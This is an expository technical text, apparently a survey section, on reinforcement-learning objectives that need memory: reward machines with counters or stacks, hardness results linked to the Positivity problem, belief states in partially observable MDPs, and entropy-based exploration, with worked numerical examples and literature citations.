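No finite memory is enough for this task. If the memory has $N$ values, the $N+1$ possible cases of borrowing 0 to $N$ tools must include two different numbers, $i$ and $j$, that leave the memory with the same value. From then on, the same actions earn the same rewards in both cases, apart from a positive discount factor. But returning $i$ tools should be better than returning $j$ after borrowing $i$, and worse after borrowing $j$. No reward on this augmented state can produce both preferences.

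A counter solves the problem. It starts at 0, goes up by 1 for each tool borrowed and down by 1 for each tool returned, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it finishes with the counter at 0.

If the store owns only 20 tools, the counter has 21 possible values, so finite memory is enough. A limit on the length of a run has the same effect. Even without either limit, a finite counter can be correct in almost all runs. If each job needs another tool with probability 1/2, a counter that stops at 10 is too small in about one run in 2,000.

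### Counters and stacks

A counting reward automaton is a reward machine with one or more counters. Its next state and reward can depend on the latest event and on whether a counter is zero. A pushdown reward machine has a stack instead, a list in which the machine can add or remove symbols only at the top.

A stack is useful when an objective depends on the order of events as well as their number. Suppose an agent opens nested boxes, each red or blue, and must close them in reverse order with lids of the matching colour. Ten boxes can come in 1,024 colour sequences, but a counter that changes by at most 1 per box has only 11 values. The machine's own states multiply the number of values by a constant, but the number of sequences doubles with each box, so the machine eventually cannot distinguish them all. A stack stores the whole sequence, with the colour of the next lid always at the top.

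The stack produces far more augmented states than a counter, though. With ten environment states, three machine states and runs of up to 20 steps, one counter gives at most 630. A stack with two symbols can hold about two million different sequences, which gives about 63 million augmented states. A designer can let the policy read only the top few symbols, but this fails if the agent has to fetch the outermost box's lid before it starts closing the others.

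A machine with two counters can simulate a stack, or any computer program, as Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s. A designer could therefore write one that simulates a program and gives a reward only if the program halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent with a two-counter machine can earn any reward.

The situation is less clear with a single counter. An MDP whose state includes a counter is a *one-counter MDP*, and its run terminates when the counter drops below zero. Piribauer and Baier (2024) note in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* that algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether some policy terminates with probability 1, and can approximate the highest probability of termination. But no known algorithm always decides whether this highest probability exceeds a given number, such as 0.7.

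### When the running total stops mattering

Some objectives need a counter even though their definitions don't mention counting. Two of them concern an agent that collects whole-number rewards, without discounting, on its way to a goal that it may never reach:

- The *partial expectation* is the average total reward if runs that miss the goal score 0.
- The *conditional expectation* is the average total reward among only the runs that reach the goal.

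A partial expectation is the expected value of a function of the trajectory, so extra memory can recover its ranking of policies. How much memory the agent needs depends on whether rewards can be negative.

Suppose an agent can either stop and reach the goal with the reward it has collected, or play another round. Each round adds 1 to its total with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the round ruins the agent, and it never reaches the goal.

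| Total so far | Score if it stops now | Expected score if it plays once more, then stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 18.9 |

The agent should play until its total reaches 9 and then stop, which gives a partial expectation of $9 \times 0.9^9 \approx 3.49$. The best memoryless policy stops with probability 1/11 before each round and achieves 2.25.

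*On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2020) would call 9 a *saturation point*, a total from which the best policy no longer needs memory. If a plan reaches the goal with probability $p$, its score from a total of $w$ is $pw$ plus a term that does not depend on $w$. When $w$ is large enough, no extra reward makes up for a lower $p$, so the agent should maximise its chance of reaching the goal and use further rewards only to break ties. If rewards are never negative, the total can't fall back below the saturation point, so the agent can stop counting there and needs only finite memory. Existing algorithms for partial and conditional expectations rely on saturation points and take exponential time.

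Piribauer and Baier found that CVaR also has a saturation point when rewards are never negative. In the method that searches over targets, an agent whose total has reached the target can no longer fall short, so the exact total stops mattering.

Conditional expectations reduce to partial ones in a similar way. A policy's conditional expectation exceeds a number $\theta$ exactly when its partial expectation is positive if the running total starts at $-\theta$. But conditional expectations can encourage extreme risks, because failed runs don't count. In the stopping game, an agent that plays until it reaches 100 has a conditional expectation of 100, although it reaches the goal in fewer than three runs out of 100,000. A higher target always gives a higher conditional expectation, so there is no best policy.

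### Rewards that can be negative

If the total can go down as well as up, the agent may never be able to stop counting. Consider a game in which each round ends play with probability 1/2 and otherwise adds 1 to the total or subtracts 1, with equal probability. When play ends, the agent can either go to the goal and score its total, or walk away and score 0. It should go to the goal exactly when its total is positive.

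This rule is simple, but no finite memory can carry it out, for the same reason as in the borrowed-tools example. Among winning streaks of length 0, 2, 4 and so on, two must leave the memory with the same value. Suppose each is followed by the same number of losses, enough to bring the smaller total to −1 and leave the larger at 1 or more. The memory again has the same value in both cases, so the agent makes the same choice and is wrong in one of them.

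The best partial expectation in this game is $1/(2\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.289, which is irrational even though every number in the game's description is a simple fraction. Piribauer and Baier's 2024 paper notes both difficulties, infinite memory and irrational values, for MDPs with positive and negative rewards.

Finite memory can do well even when the exact optimum needs infinite memory. A memoryless agent scores 0 in this game, because its wins and losses cancel out if it cashes in. But an agent with a counter that runs from −10 to 10 and then sticks has the wrong count in only about one run in a million, and its average score is less than 0.0001 below the optimum.

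### The Positivity problem

In the cash-in game, it is easy to see what the agent should do at each total, but nobody knows how to work this out in general. Piribauer and Baier proved that the general problem is hard by connecting such objectives to a famous question about sequences.

A linear recurrence sequence is a list of numbers in which each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous $k$ terms. The number $k$ is the order of the sequence, so the Fibonacci sequence has order 2. The *Positivity problem* is to find an algorithm that decides, from the weights and the first $k$ terms, whether every term is at least 0.

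Computing terms one by one will find a negative term if there is one, but it never proves that there isn't. Take the sequence that starts with 1, 1 and continues by the rule

$$u_{n+2} = 2u_{n+1} - 1.0001\,u_n.$$

The first 158 terms are all positive and the next is negative. For a recurrence of such low order, a formula can show whether a term will be negative, because the terms oscillate like a cosine with a very long period. At higher orders, several oscillations can combine, and a term may come extremely close to zero with no known way to predict whether a later term will cross zero.

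*A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem is solvable for sequences of order up to 5, and up to order 9 if the characteristic polynomial has no repeated roots. Solving it for all sequences of order 6 would require substantial new results on how well fractions can approximate certain transcendental numbers.

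The Positivity problem is at least as hard as the *Skolem problem*, which asks whether some term of a linear recurrence sequence equals zero. If the integers $v_n$ form a linear recurrence sequence, so do the numbers $v_n^2 - 1$, which are all at least 0 exactly when no $v_n$ is 0. An algorithm for Positivity would therefore also solve the Skolem problem, which has been open for nearly a century.

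Bacik and colleagues described both problems as open in July 2026. AI has since settled many questions in theoretical computer science, but apparently not these two. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists theory results from an internal OpenAI model up to October 7, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but nothing on either problem. Noubissie (2026), in *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials*, still described the Skolem problem as open on November 10, so no algorithm for Positivity was known either. Hagihara (2026), in *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions*, reports the same status that month and extends the partial methods to some third-order sequences whose weights change with $n$.

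### From a sequence to an MDP

Piribauer and Baier show how to turn any linear recurrence sequence into a finite MDP in which the best policy depends on the signs of the terms. The sequence above can illustrate this for partial expectations.

The first step is to divide each term $u_n$ by $4^n$. This changes no signs, and the rule becomes

$$v_{n+2} = 0.5\,v_{n+1} - 0.0625\,v_n,$$

with the last coefficient rounded. The coefficients are now small enough to serve as probabilities once the minus sign is removed.

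The MDP has two states, $s$ and $t$. From $t$, with probability 0.5 the agent loses 1 from its total and stays in $t$. With probability 0.0625 it loses 2 and moves to $s$. Otherwise it fails and scores 0. From $s$ the same things happen with the two states exchanged. Let $D(n)$ be the score from $t$ minus the score from $s$ when the total is $n$. Then

$$D(n) = 0.5\,D(n-1) - 0.0625\,D(n-2),$$

which is the rule for the sequence. Moving to the other state swaps the two scores, and this supplies the minus sign.

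The first two terms require a second set of states. When the total has fallen to 0 or 1, the agent should leave for the goal, with scores that make $D(0)$ and $D(1)$ match those terms up to a common positive factor. The total isn't part of the environment's state, so transitions and rewards can't depend on it. The construction therefore gives the agent an exit at every step and sets the rewards so that an optimal agent takes it at the right totals.

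Finally, the run begins with a random number of steps that each add 1 to the total, after which the agent chooses between $s$ and $t$. Every total has some chance of occurring. Always choosing $t$ gives an expected score $\theta$, a fraction that the designer can compute exactly. Some policy beats $\theta$ if and only if $s$ is better than $t$ for some total, which happens if and only if some term of the sequence is negative. In this example, the agent should choose $t$ for every total from 0 to 157 and $s$ at 158. The best choice keeps switching forever as the total increases, so there is no saturation point.

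An algorithm that could always decide whether the best partial expectation exceeds a given fraction would therefore solve the Positivity problem. By changing the states that supply the first terms, and by translating one objective into another, Piribauer and Baier prove the same for

- conditional expectations;
- the CVaR of the total reward before reaching a goal;
- the probability that this total exceeds a bound, and the quantiles of the total;
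- energy objectives, which require a resource such as a battery never to run out;
- the probability and the expected time of termination in one-counter MDPs.

All of these except the last are difficult only when rewards can be both positive and negative. The difficulty has also been proved for a version of the partial expectation with two nonnegative reward functions.

Bacik and colleagues give a sequence of order 10 for which they could not solve the Positivity problem. The construction turns this sequence into a specific finite MDP and fraction, and nobody can tell whether the best policy beats that fraction without the answer to the Positivity problem for the sequence.

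These theorems are about exact comparisons, but a designer can usually accept an approximation. In the example, choosing $t$ instead of $s$ at a total of 158 lowers the agent's score by less than $10^{-96}$. Approximation algorithms exist for partial expectations, conditional expectations and termination probabilities. The theorems also don't show that the exact problems are undecidable. Piribauer and Baier know of no natural problem with a single reward function and a single objective on a finite MDP that has been proved undecidable, although some problems on MDPs with two or more reward functions are undecidable.

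The earlier methods for CVaR are consistent with this result because they use a finite horizon or discounting, either of which limits how much later rewards can matter. The result applies when a run can last arbitrarily long and late rewards count as much as early ones.

The same difficulty can arise in tasks without numerical rewards. Piribauer and Baier (2020) consider the *long-run probability* of a property, which is the probability that the rest of an endless run satisfies the property, averaged over the steps of the run. For properties of the form "$a$ stays true until $b$ happens", a saturation point exists, this time for the number of consecutive visits to certain states. But they found that the problem is again at least as hard as Positivity for a slightly more complicated property that a very small automaton can check.

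### Environments with infinitely many states

Adding an unbounded counter to the state gives the augmented MDP infinitely many states. Some environments, such as a queue with no maximum length, are already infinite. A memoryless policy on the product with a deterministic automaton is enough to maximise the probability of any omega-regular objective in a finite MDP, but in an infinite one even a simple condition can require more memory than the automaton provides.

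Suppose a robot operates a press that needs to cool down. If the robot uses the press after waiting $n$ steps, it jams with probability $2^{-n}$. Each use resets the cooling time to 0, and the state is the current cooling time. The robot must use the press infinitely often, but the press may jam only finitely many times. This is a *parity objective*, which ranks events by priority and depends on the highest-ranked event that occurs infinitely often.

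A robot that always waits 20 steps jams the press about once in a million uses. Because it uses the press forever, it is certain to jam the press infinitely often. Varying the waiting time at random doesn't help. If the robot's memory is finite, each memory value comes with some fixed chance of a jam at the next use, and at least one value recurs forever, so every policy with finite memory has a success probability of 0.

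A robot that counts its uses can wait one step before the first use, two before the second, and so on. The expected number of jams over the whole endless run is then

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1,$$

so the number of jams is finite with probability 1. The robot succeeds with certainty. Unlike in the cash-in game, a large finite counter is no substitute for an unbounded one. A counter that stops at 20 still succeeds with probability 0.

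A clock that counts every step since the start would also work. The robot could wait until the chance of a jam is below $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the current time. These chances also have a finite sum.

If the first jam destroys the press, the task becomes a *Büchi objective*, which requires only that some event happen infinitely often. No policy succeeds with certainty, but waiting ten steps longer before every use gives a success probability of at least 0.999. With finite memory, that probability is again 0. In 1979, T. P. Hill asked whether a policy that sees only the state and the number of steps so far can always come arbitrarily close to the best probability for such objectives. Stefan Kiefer, Richard Mayr and colleagues answered in 2019 that it can't, but that one extra bit of memory is enough.

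Other objectives also require the running total. Mayr and Eric Munday studied two in 2021: keeping the long-run average reward from ending up below zero, and doing the same for the total reward. In the hardest cases, an agent must track both the number of steps and the reward collected so far to come close to the best probability of meeting the objective.

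## What if the objective depends on hidden variables?

An agent can keep a counter, a running total or an automaton up to date only if it observes the events that change them, and often it doesn't. A delivery robot may not detect whether its gripper closed on the package or on air, and a car's camera may miss the colour of a traffic light. The agent then has to keep track of how likely each possibility is.

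### The belief state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see directly. After action $a$ leads to state $s'$, the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s', a)$. Its belief state $b$ gives the probability of each environment state, given everything the agent has done and observed so far. Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

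The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all $s'$, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief is a memory in the sense of the first section, because a fixed rule computes it from the old belief, the action and the observation. The probability of each observation also depends on the past only through the current belief. Beliefs are therefore the states of an ordinary MDP, whose reward is the expected reward

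$$\bar r(b, a) = \sum_{s, s'} b(s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)\,R(s, a, s').$$

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so every policy the agent can carry out has the same expected return under $\bar r$ as under the hidden reward $R$, and both rewards rank these policies in the same order. However, the agent must know the transition and observation probabilities. If it sees its rewards while acting, it must also treat them as observations, since they can reveal the hidden state.

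### One report or two

Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a package half the time, and a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports whether the package is aboard. The robot gets a reward of 10 for making the delivery with the package and 0 for making it without. It can also go back to the shelf first and make sure it has the package, which carries a penalty of 1, for a total of 9.

After one "yes", the probability that the package is aboard is

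$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

After a second "yes", it is $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) \approx 0.94$.

| Reports | Belief that the package is aboard | Deliver now | Go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Yes | 0.8 | 8 | 9 |
| Yes, yes | 0.94 | 9.41 | 9 |
| Yes, no | 0.5 | 5 | 9 |

The robot should deliver only if its belief is above 0.9, which takes two "yes" reports. After the first "yes", the probability of a second is 0.68. Waiting for one more report is worth $0.68 \times 9.41 + 0.32 \times 9 \approx 9.28$, compared with 9 for acting now, so the robot should give up to 0.28 in reward to get it. Planning on beliefs makes this comparison automatically, because checking the sensor is one of the actions it considers.

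The belief here depends only on how many more times the sensor has reported "yes" than "no". That difference has no upper limit, so even one hidden bit can require an unbounded counter.

These numbers are for a sensor whose errors are independent from one report to the next. If a scratch on the lens causes the errors, the second report repeats the first, so the belief stays at 0.8 and the robot should go back.

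### When a belief about the environment is too little

A belief over environment states is enough for a Markov reward but may not be enough for a reward that depends on the past. *Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, León and Malvone, 2022) gives an example, which we restate using rooms. An agent starts in room 1 with probability 0.3 or room 2 with probability 0.7, and it can't tell which. It moves to a hall, chooses one of the two rooms and earns a reward of 1 if it didn't start in that room.

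When the agent is in the hall, its belief over environment states puts probability 1 on the hall and contains nothing about the starting room. The agent needs a joint belief over the environment state and the state of an automaton that records the starting room. This joint belief still has the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 for the starting room, so the agent chooses room 1 and succeeds 70% of the time.

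Separate beliefs about the environment and the automaton would also be insufficient, because they lose the correlation between the two. Suppose a robot is in hall A or hall B with equal probability and presses a switch that works only in hall A. The automaton records whether the switch worked. If the robot then sees a sign for hall A, it can be certain that the switch worked, provided its belief links the switch working to being in hall A. With separate beliefs, it would still assign a probability of one half to the switch having worked.

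Belardinelli and colleagues use their example to warn against adding memory to what the agent observes. Suppose a designer adds the previous room to both the state and the agent's observations. All rewards and transition probabilities still match the original problem, but the agent in the hall can now see where it started. Its best policy succeeds every time, but an agent in the original problem couldn't follow that policy. The designer can prevent this by adding the memory to the hidden state but not to the observations.

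Belardinelli and colleagues instead require the two problems to give equal rewards to matching sequences of beliefs, and prove that optimal policies then carry over. But they compute the reward of a sequence of beliefs by multiplying the probabilities of the states at each step, which treats those states as independent. Suppose a hidden state has two equally likely values and never changes, and the reward is 1 if the state is the same at the start and the end. The expected reward is 1, but their formula gives 1/2. Their guarantee therefore applies to true expected rewards only when the formula happens to be correct, as in the two-room example, a restriction that a joint belief avoids.

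### A hidden running total

If the objective is a utility of the return and the rewards are hidden, the running total is hidden too. In the two-step gamble from earlier sections, the first payment is 0 or 2. The agent then chooses between a safe 1 and a gamble that pays 3 or 0 with equal probability, and it needs a total of at least 3. Suppose it learns about the first payment only through a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The safe choice succeeds only if the first payment was 2, while the gamble succeeds half the time after either payment. The agent should play safe after a report of 2, which succeeds 80% of the time, and gamble after a report of 0. Overall, it succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 50% if it sees nothing and 75% if it sees the payment itself.

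The hidden total may also be correlated with the hidden state, since a machine that is secretly faulty may have been costing more all along. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, therefore use a joint belief $\mu$ over the hidden part of the state, $y$, and the accumulated cost, $c$. With finitely many states, their update is

$$\mu'(y', c') \propto \sum_y P(x', y' \mid x, y, a)\;\mu\bigl(y,\; c' - z\,l(x, y, a)\bigr),$$

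where $x$ is the part of the state that the agent sees, $l$ is the cost of the step, $z$ is the discount factor so far, and $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Each possible hidden state adds its own cost to the total, and the new observation $x'$ shifts probability towards the hidden states that predicted it.

They prove that, over a finite horizon, some optimal policy depends only on $x$, $\mu$, $z$ and the time left. The proof requires bounded costs and some continuity conditions, which hold whenever there are finitely many states and actions. They also extend the result to infinite horizons with discounting. In their example, a house seller doesn't know a parameter that affects both the distribution of offers and the cost of waiting. The best policy is to accept the first offer above a threshold that depends on the joint belief.

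The joint belief simplifies in two cases. If the cost doesn't depend on the hidden state, the agent knows the total cost so far and needs only that and the usual belief. If the utility is exponential, a reweighted belief over the hidden state is enough. As before, past costs only multiply the value of each option by a factor, but this factor now differs between hidden states, so the agent has to multiply it into their probabilities. For example, suppose two hidden states are equally likely, the total cost so far is 0 under one and 1 under the other, and the agent minimises the expected value of $e^{\text{cost}}$. The weights are 1 and $e$, so the agent should plan as if the costlier state had probability 0.73.

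### Reward machines with noisy labels

A reward machine changes state when it receives labels such as "red light" or "package aboard". In practice, a sensor or image classifier has to detect these labels, and it makes mistakes. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the resulting problem is equivalent to a POMDP in which each hidden state pairs an environment state with a machine state. A better detector can make a good policy much easier to learn, but it doesn't change the best possible policy, because it works from the same observations that the agent already has.

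They compare three ways of tracking the machine state, which they had studied under partly different names in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022):

- *Thresholding* accepts the most likely label as true and keeps a single guess of the machine state.
- *Independent belief updating* keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it as if the label at each step were independent of the labels before.
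- *Temporal dependency modelling* predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, usually with a recurrent neural network that has learned from examples with the true machine state.

Independent updating looks like Bayes' rule but can give badly wrong probabilities. Suppose a machine moves from "empty" to "loaded" when the label "package aboard" is true, and the detector turns each "yes" into a probability of 0.8 and each "no" into 0.2. If two reports give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the method assigns probability $1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$ to "loaded".

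| Reports | Correct belief | Independent updating |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Yes, yes | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Yes, no | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| No, no | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| No, eleven times in a row | Below 0.000001 | 0.91 |

In effect, the method treats every report as a new chance that the package is aboard, although it either was aboard all along or never was. The probability of "loaded" can only rise, because the machine cannot return to "empty". After eleven reports that the package is missing, this probability passes 0.9 and the robot sets off to deliver. Li and colleagues prove that a better detector cannot always fix this. In some partially observable environments, no detector that judges one step at a time can make independent updating correct, because later evidence sometimes has to lower the probability of an earlier event.

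Their experiments produced the same kind of error. In one task, a robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it couldn't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. In another, a car that could only see forwards had to fetch a package through a junction without running a red light. In the third, a cleaning robot had to finish three chores in a kitchen, and each chore had a 1/3 chance of already being done.

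| Task | Thresholding | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Digs in a pyrite cell that it takes for gold, then leaves | Digs in the same cell again and again | Digs in several cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Wanders about outside | Does the chores |

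Digging once in a cell with a 0.3 probability of gold gives the right belief, 0.3. Independent updating raises this to 0.51 after a second dig, even though digging again doesn't change whether the cell contained gold. Outside the kitchen, independent updating raises the probability that a given chore is done to $1 - (2/3)^t$ after $t$ steps, or 98% after ten, so the robot has little reason to go in. Thresholding did well in the kitchen partly by luck, because it rounded each chore's 1/3 down to "not done". The same rounding made the car unsafe. A car in reverse can't see the light, which is red less than half the time, so thresholding recorded no violation.

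Over eight runs per task, temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as an agent with the true labels and ended with a similar return. It also did so in a fourth task, in which a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. The other two methods worked there too, probably because the car could drive closer to a pillar when it was unclear whether the car had reached it. Recurrent agents without access to the reward machine made little progress in any task, although they can in principle represent an optimal policy.

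The best method also requires the most work from the designer. Except in the gold task, Li and colleagues trained its predictor on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true machine states, and each new machine needs a new predictor. Thresholding and independent updating can reuse a general detector. In the traffic task, the 2024 vision-language model GPT-4o, with no special training, was nearly as accurate as a detector trained for the task.

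The 2022 experiments varied the size of the errors in the gold task. Thresholding did well until an error was large enough to misclassify a cell, then failed. Independent updating did poorly overall. A version that counted only the first dig in each cell was much more robust, but it relies on a table of cells and does not extend to large environments, where a designer can't list which labels go together.

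Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels, and show that even an accurate sensor can mislead when an event is rare. If 2 of 108 cells contain a coffee machine and a sensor is right 99% of the time, a detection means coffee with a probability of only 0.65. Their agent updates its belief over machine states independently at each step. If it looks at the same cell again and detects nothing, the belief stays at about 0.65, whereas applying Bayes' rule to both observations gives 0.02. Even so, Parac and colleagues found that their agents did about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than recurrent agents without one.

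### What no algorithm can decide

Beliefs make hidden variables manageable in principle, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists that succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The same holds for thresholds on discounted, total and average reward over an infinite horizon.

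The proof starts from probabilistic automata, which amount to POMDPs whose observations carry no information. A plan in such a POMDP is a list of actions, and earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide whether some list succeeds with high enough probability. Fully observed MDPs are much easier, and the hardness results in the previous section did not apply to the simple goal of reaching a state.

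When variables are hidden, even approximating the best probability of success can be impossible. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) describes the known result that, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, no algorithm can always tell whether some plan succeeds with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ or every plan succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. Discounting makes approximation possible because a planner can ignore the distant future. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003 to the return.

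### What finite memory can guarantee

Chatterjee and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide whether some finite-memory policy meets an omega-regular objective with probability 1, in time exponential in the size of the problem. The same is true for meeting the objective with probability above 0. Both questions are undecidable if the agent may use infinite memory. For thresholds such as 0.7, the question is undecidable even when the agent is restricted to finite memory, as long as that memory can be of any finite size.

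Restricting policies to finite memory can rule out every policy that works. An example is the press from the previous section, which a robot must use infinitely often but jam only finitely often. If the temperature is hidden, the environment needs only two states, hot and cool, instead of infinitely many. Each step of waiting cools a hot press with probability 1/2, and each use heats it again. After $n$ steps of waiting, the robot believes the press is hot with probability $2^{-n}$. This equals the earlier chance of a jam, so a robot that counts its uses can again succeed with certainty, but one with finite memory cannot. The algorithm would determine only that no finite-memory policy works.

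If some finite-memory policy works, then one with at most $2^{3dn}$ memory values also works, where $n$ is the number of states and $d$ is the number of priority levels in the objective. With ten states and two levels, that is about $10^{18}$ values. Even reaching a goal can require exponential memory. Remembering only which states are possible, without their probabilities, is not always enough. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which no policy based on that set succeeds with certainty, but another finite-memory policy does.

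Restricting policies to a small memory makes some questions easier. Without a memory limit, no algorithm can always decide whether policies can come arbitrarily close to certain success. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) proves that this problem is NP-complete for small-memory policies when the objective is to reach a goal, so an algorithm can solve it but may take a long time.

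Checking a given policy is easier than finding one. If the policy has finite memory, then the environment state, the automaton state and the memory together form a Markov chain, and a designer who knows the transition probabilities can compute the exact chance of success by solving linear equations. The designer can count on that probability, even though it may be impossible to tell how far the policy is from the best one.

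## Which objectives about distributions and policies stay out of reach?

An agent that has no task yet can still prepare for later ones by exploring its environment evenly. Designers often measure this by the entropy of the agent's visits,

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\log_2 d(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time that the agent spends in state $s$. The entropy is 0 bits if the agent never leaves one state. It reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$ bits, if the agent divides its time equally among $n$ states. Whether memory can recover this objective depends on whether the designer averages the visits before or after computing the entropy.

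### Two rooms and two entropies

Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms at the start of each episode and stays there until it ends. If the agent picks the room by tossing a fair coin, it spends half its time in each room on average, so the distribution of its visits averaged over episodes has an entropy of 1 bit. But it visits only one room in each episode, so the entropy within an episode is 0.

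| Objective | Always room 1 | Always room 2 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average visits | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the entropy within each episode | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first objective fails the coin test because it ranks two policies equally but ranks a mixture of them above both. No memory added to the state can therefore recover its ordering of policies.

The second objective is the expected value of a function of the trajectory, so a Markov reward can express its whole ordering of policies once the state includes memory. The agent receives a single reward at the last step, equal to the entropy of its state visits during the episode. The memory only needs to hold the number of visits to each state, because the entropy depends only on those counts. With three states and ten steps, there are 66 possible sets of final counts, compared with 59,049 sequences of states.

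### A game against a forecaster

A designer can still look for a policy that maximises the entropy of the average visits. CVaR is the highest of a family of expected values, which is why a search over targets can optimise it. Entropy is the lowest of such a family:

$$H(d) = \min_q \sum_s d(s)\,\log_2\frac{1}{q(s)}.$$

Here $q$ is a forecast of where the agent will be, and $\log_2(1/q(s))$ is the surprise of finding the agent in $s$. The best forecast is $d$. For a fixed $q$, the surprise is an ordinary Markov reward. Maximising entropy is therefore a game in which the agent tries to be hard to predict and an opponent keeps improving the forecast.

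Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, gave an efficient algorithm based on this kind of changing reward. It keeps a mixture of policies and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture visits each state.
2. Set the reward to the gradient of the objective at those frequencies. For entropy, this pays more for states that the mixture rarely visits.
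3. Find a policy that is optimal for this reward, and add it to the mixture with a small weight.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to a general game between an agent and a second algorithm that sets the reward. This game covers every concave function of the occupancy measure, including how closely an agent's visits match an expert's. After $K$ rounds, the average of the agent's policies is within about $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the optimum, up to a constant factor.

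The final reward of this game cannot replace the objective. In the two-room example, the best forecast against an optimal agent is one half for each room. This gives a reward of 1 in both rooms, so every policy earns the same reward. Always entering room 1 is therefore a best response to this reward, even though its entropy is 0.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for Markov rewards. Every such reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but for some objectives in some environments, no deterministic policy is optimal. Memory within the episode doesn't help in the two rooms, because a history-dependent reward also has a deterministic optimal policy, and an agent following it enters the same room every time.

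The mixture solves the problem. If the first policy enters room 1, the reward for room 2 rises, so the next policy enters room 2. After three rounds with equal weights, the mixture's time is split two to one between the rooms, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. After 101 rounds the entropy is above 0.999 bits, although each policy in the mixture has an entropy of 0.

The agent has to draw a policy from the mixture before the run starts, because averaging the policies' action probabilities can give a worse result. Suppose an agent goes left or right, then chooses between A and B after going left, or between B and C after going right. One policy goes left with probability 2/3 and then picks A or B evenly, but always picks C after going right. A second policy is its mirror image. Each policy ends in A, B and C equally often, but averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that ends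 there with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. A single memoryless policy can still match any mixture's average visits by taking each action in each state as often as the mixture does there, so memory doesn't help the agent with this objective either.

The algorithm's guarantees are much weaker than its practical results. The bound that Hazan and colleagues prove requires about 24 million rounds of planning for an error of 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) in an environment with 100 states. In their experiments with two simple control tasks and a simulated four-legged robot, the agents reached most of the accessible states within a small number of rounds.

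### When the best response is unique

The tie between the rooms disappears if the designer also penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* uses this in a game for training language models, where the objective depends on the distribution of a model's final answers. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed opponent, the model's best response is

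$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,q(E(y)),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $y$ is a complete output, $E(y)$ is the answer it contains and $q$ is the opponent's choice. This best response is unique and usually random. At an equilibrium of the game it is therefore optimal by itself, and the designer doesn't need a mixture. In the two rooms, with a fair coin as the reference policy, the best response to equal rewards is to toss the coin.

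### One run or many

Much of the work on the entropy of an agent's average state visits implicitly assumes that the agent will run infinitely many times. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, argue that designers often care about a single run. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both, passing back through the middle.

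A memoryless agent tosses a coin each time it is in the middle, so it explores the same room twice in half of its runs. If we ignore the time spent in the middle, each such run has 1 bit less entropy than a run that covers both rooms. Averaged over many runs, visits are still split evenly between the rooms. An agent that remembers which room it has seen covers both rooms every time. A clock would also work in this example, because the agent always returns to the middle at the same step.

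Mutti and colleagues prove that a memoryless policy is always enough to maximise the entropy of the average visits, but maximising the expected entropy within a single run can require memory. With memory, the best policy for a single run can be deterministic. In one test with three states and nine steps, remembering the previous state was enough. In another, where a current pushed the agent back, any memory shorter than the full history lowered the result.

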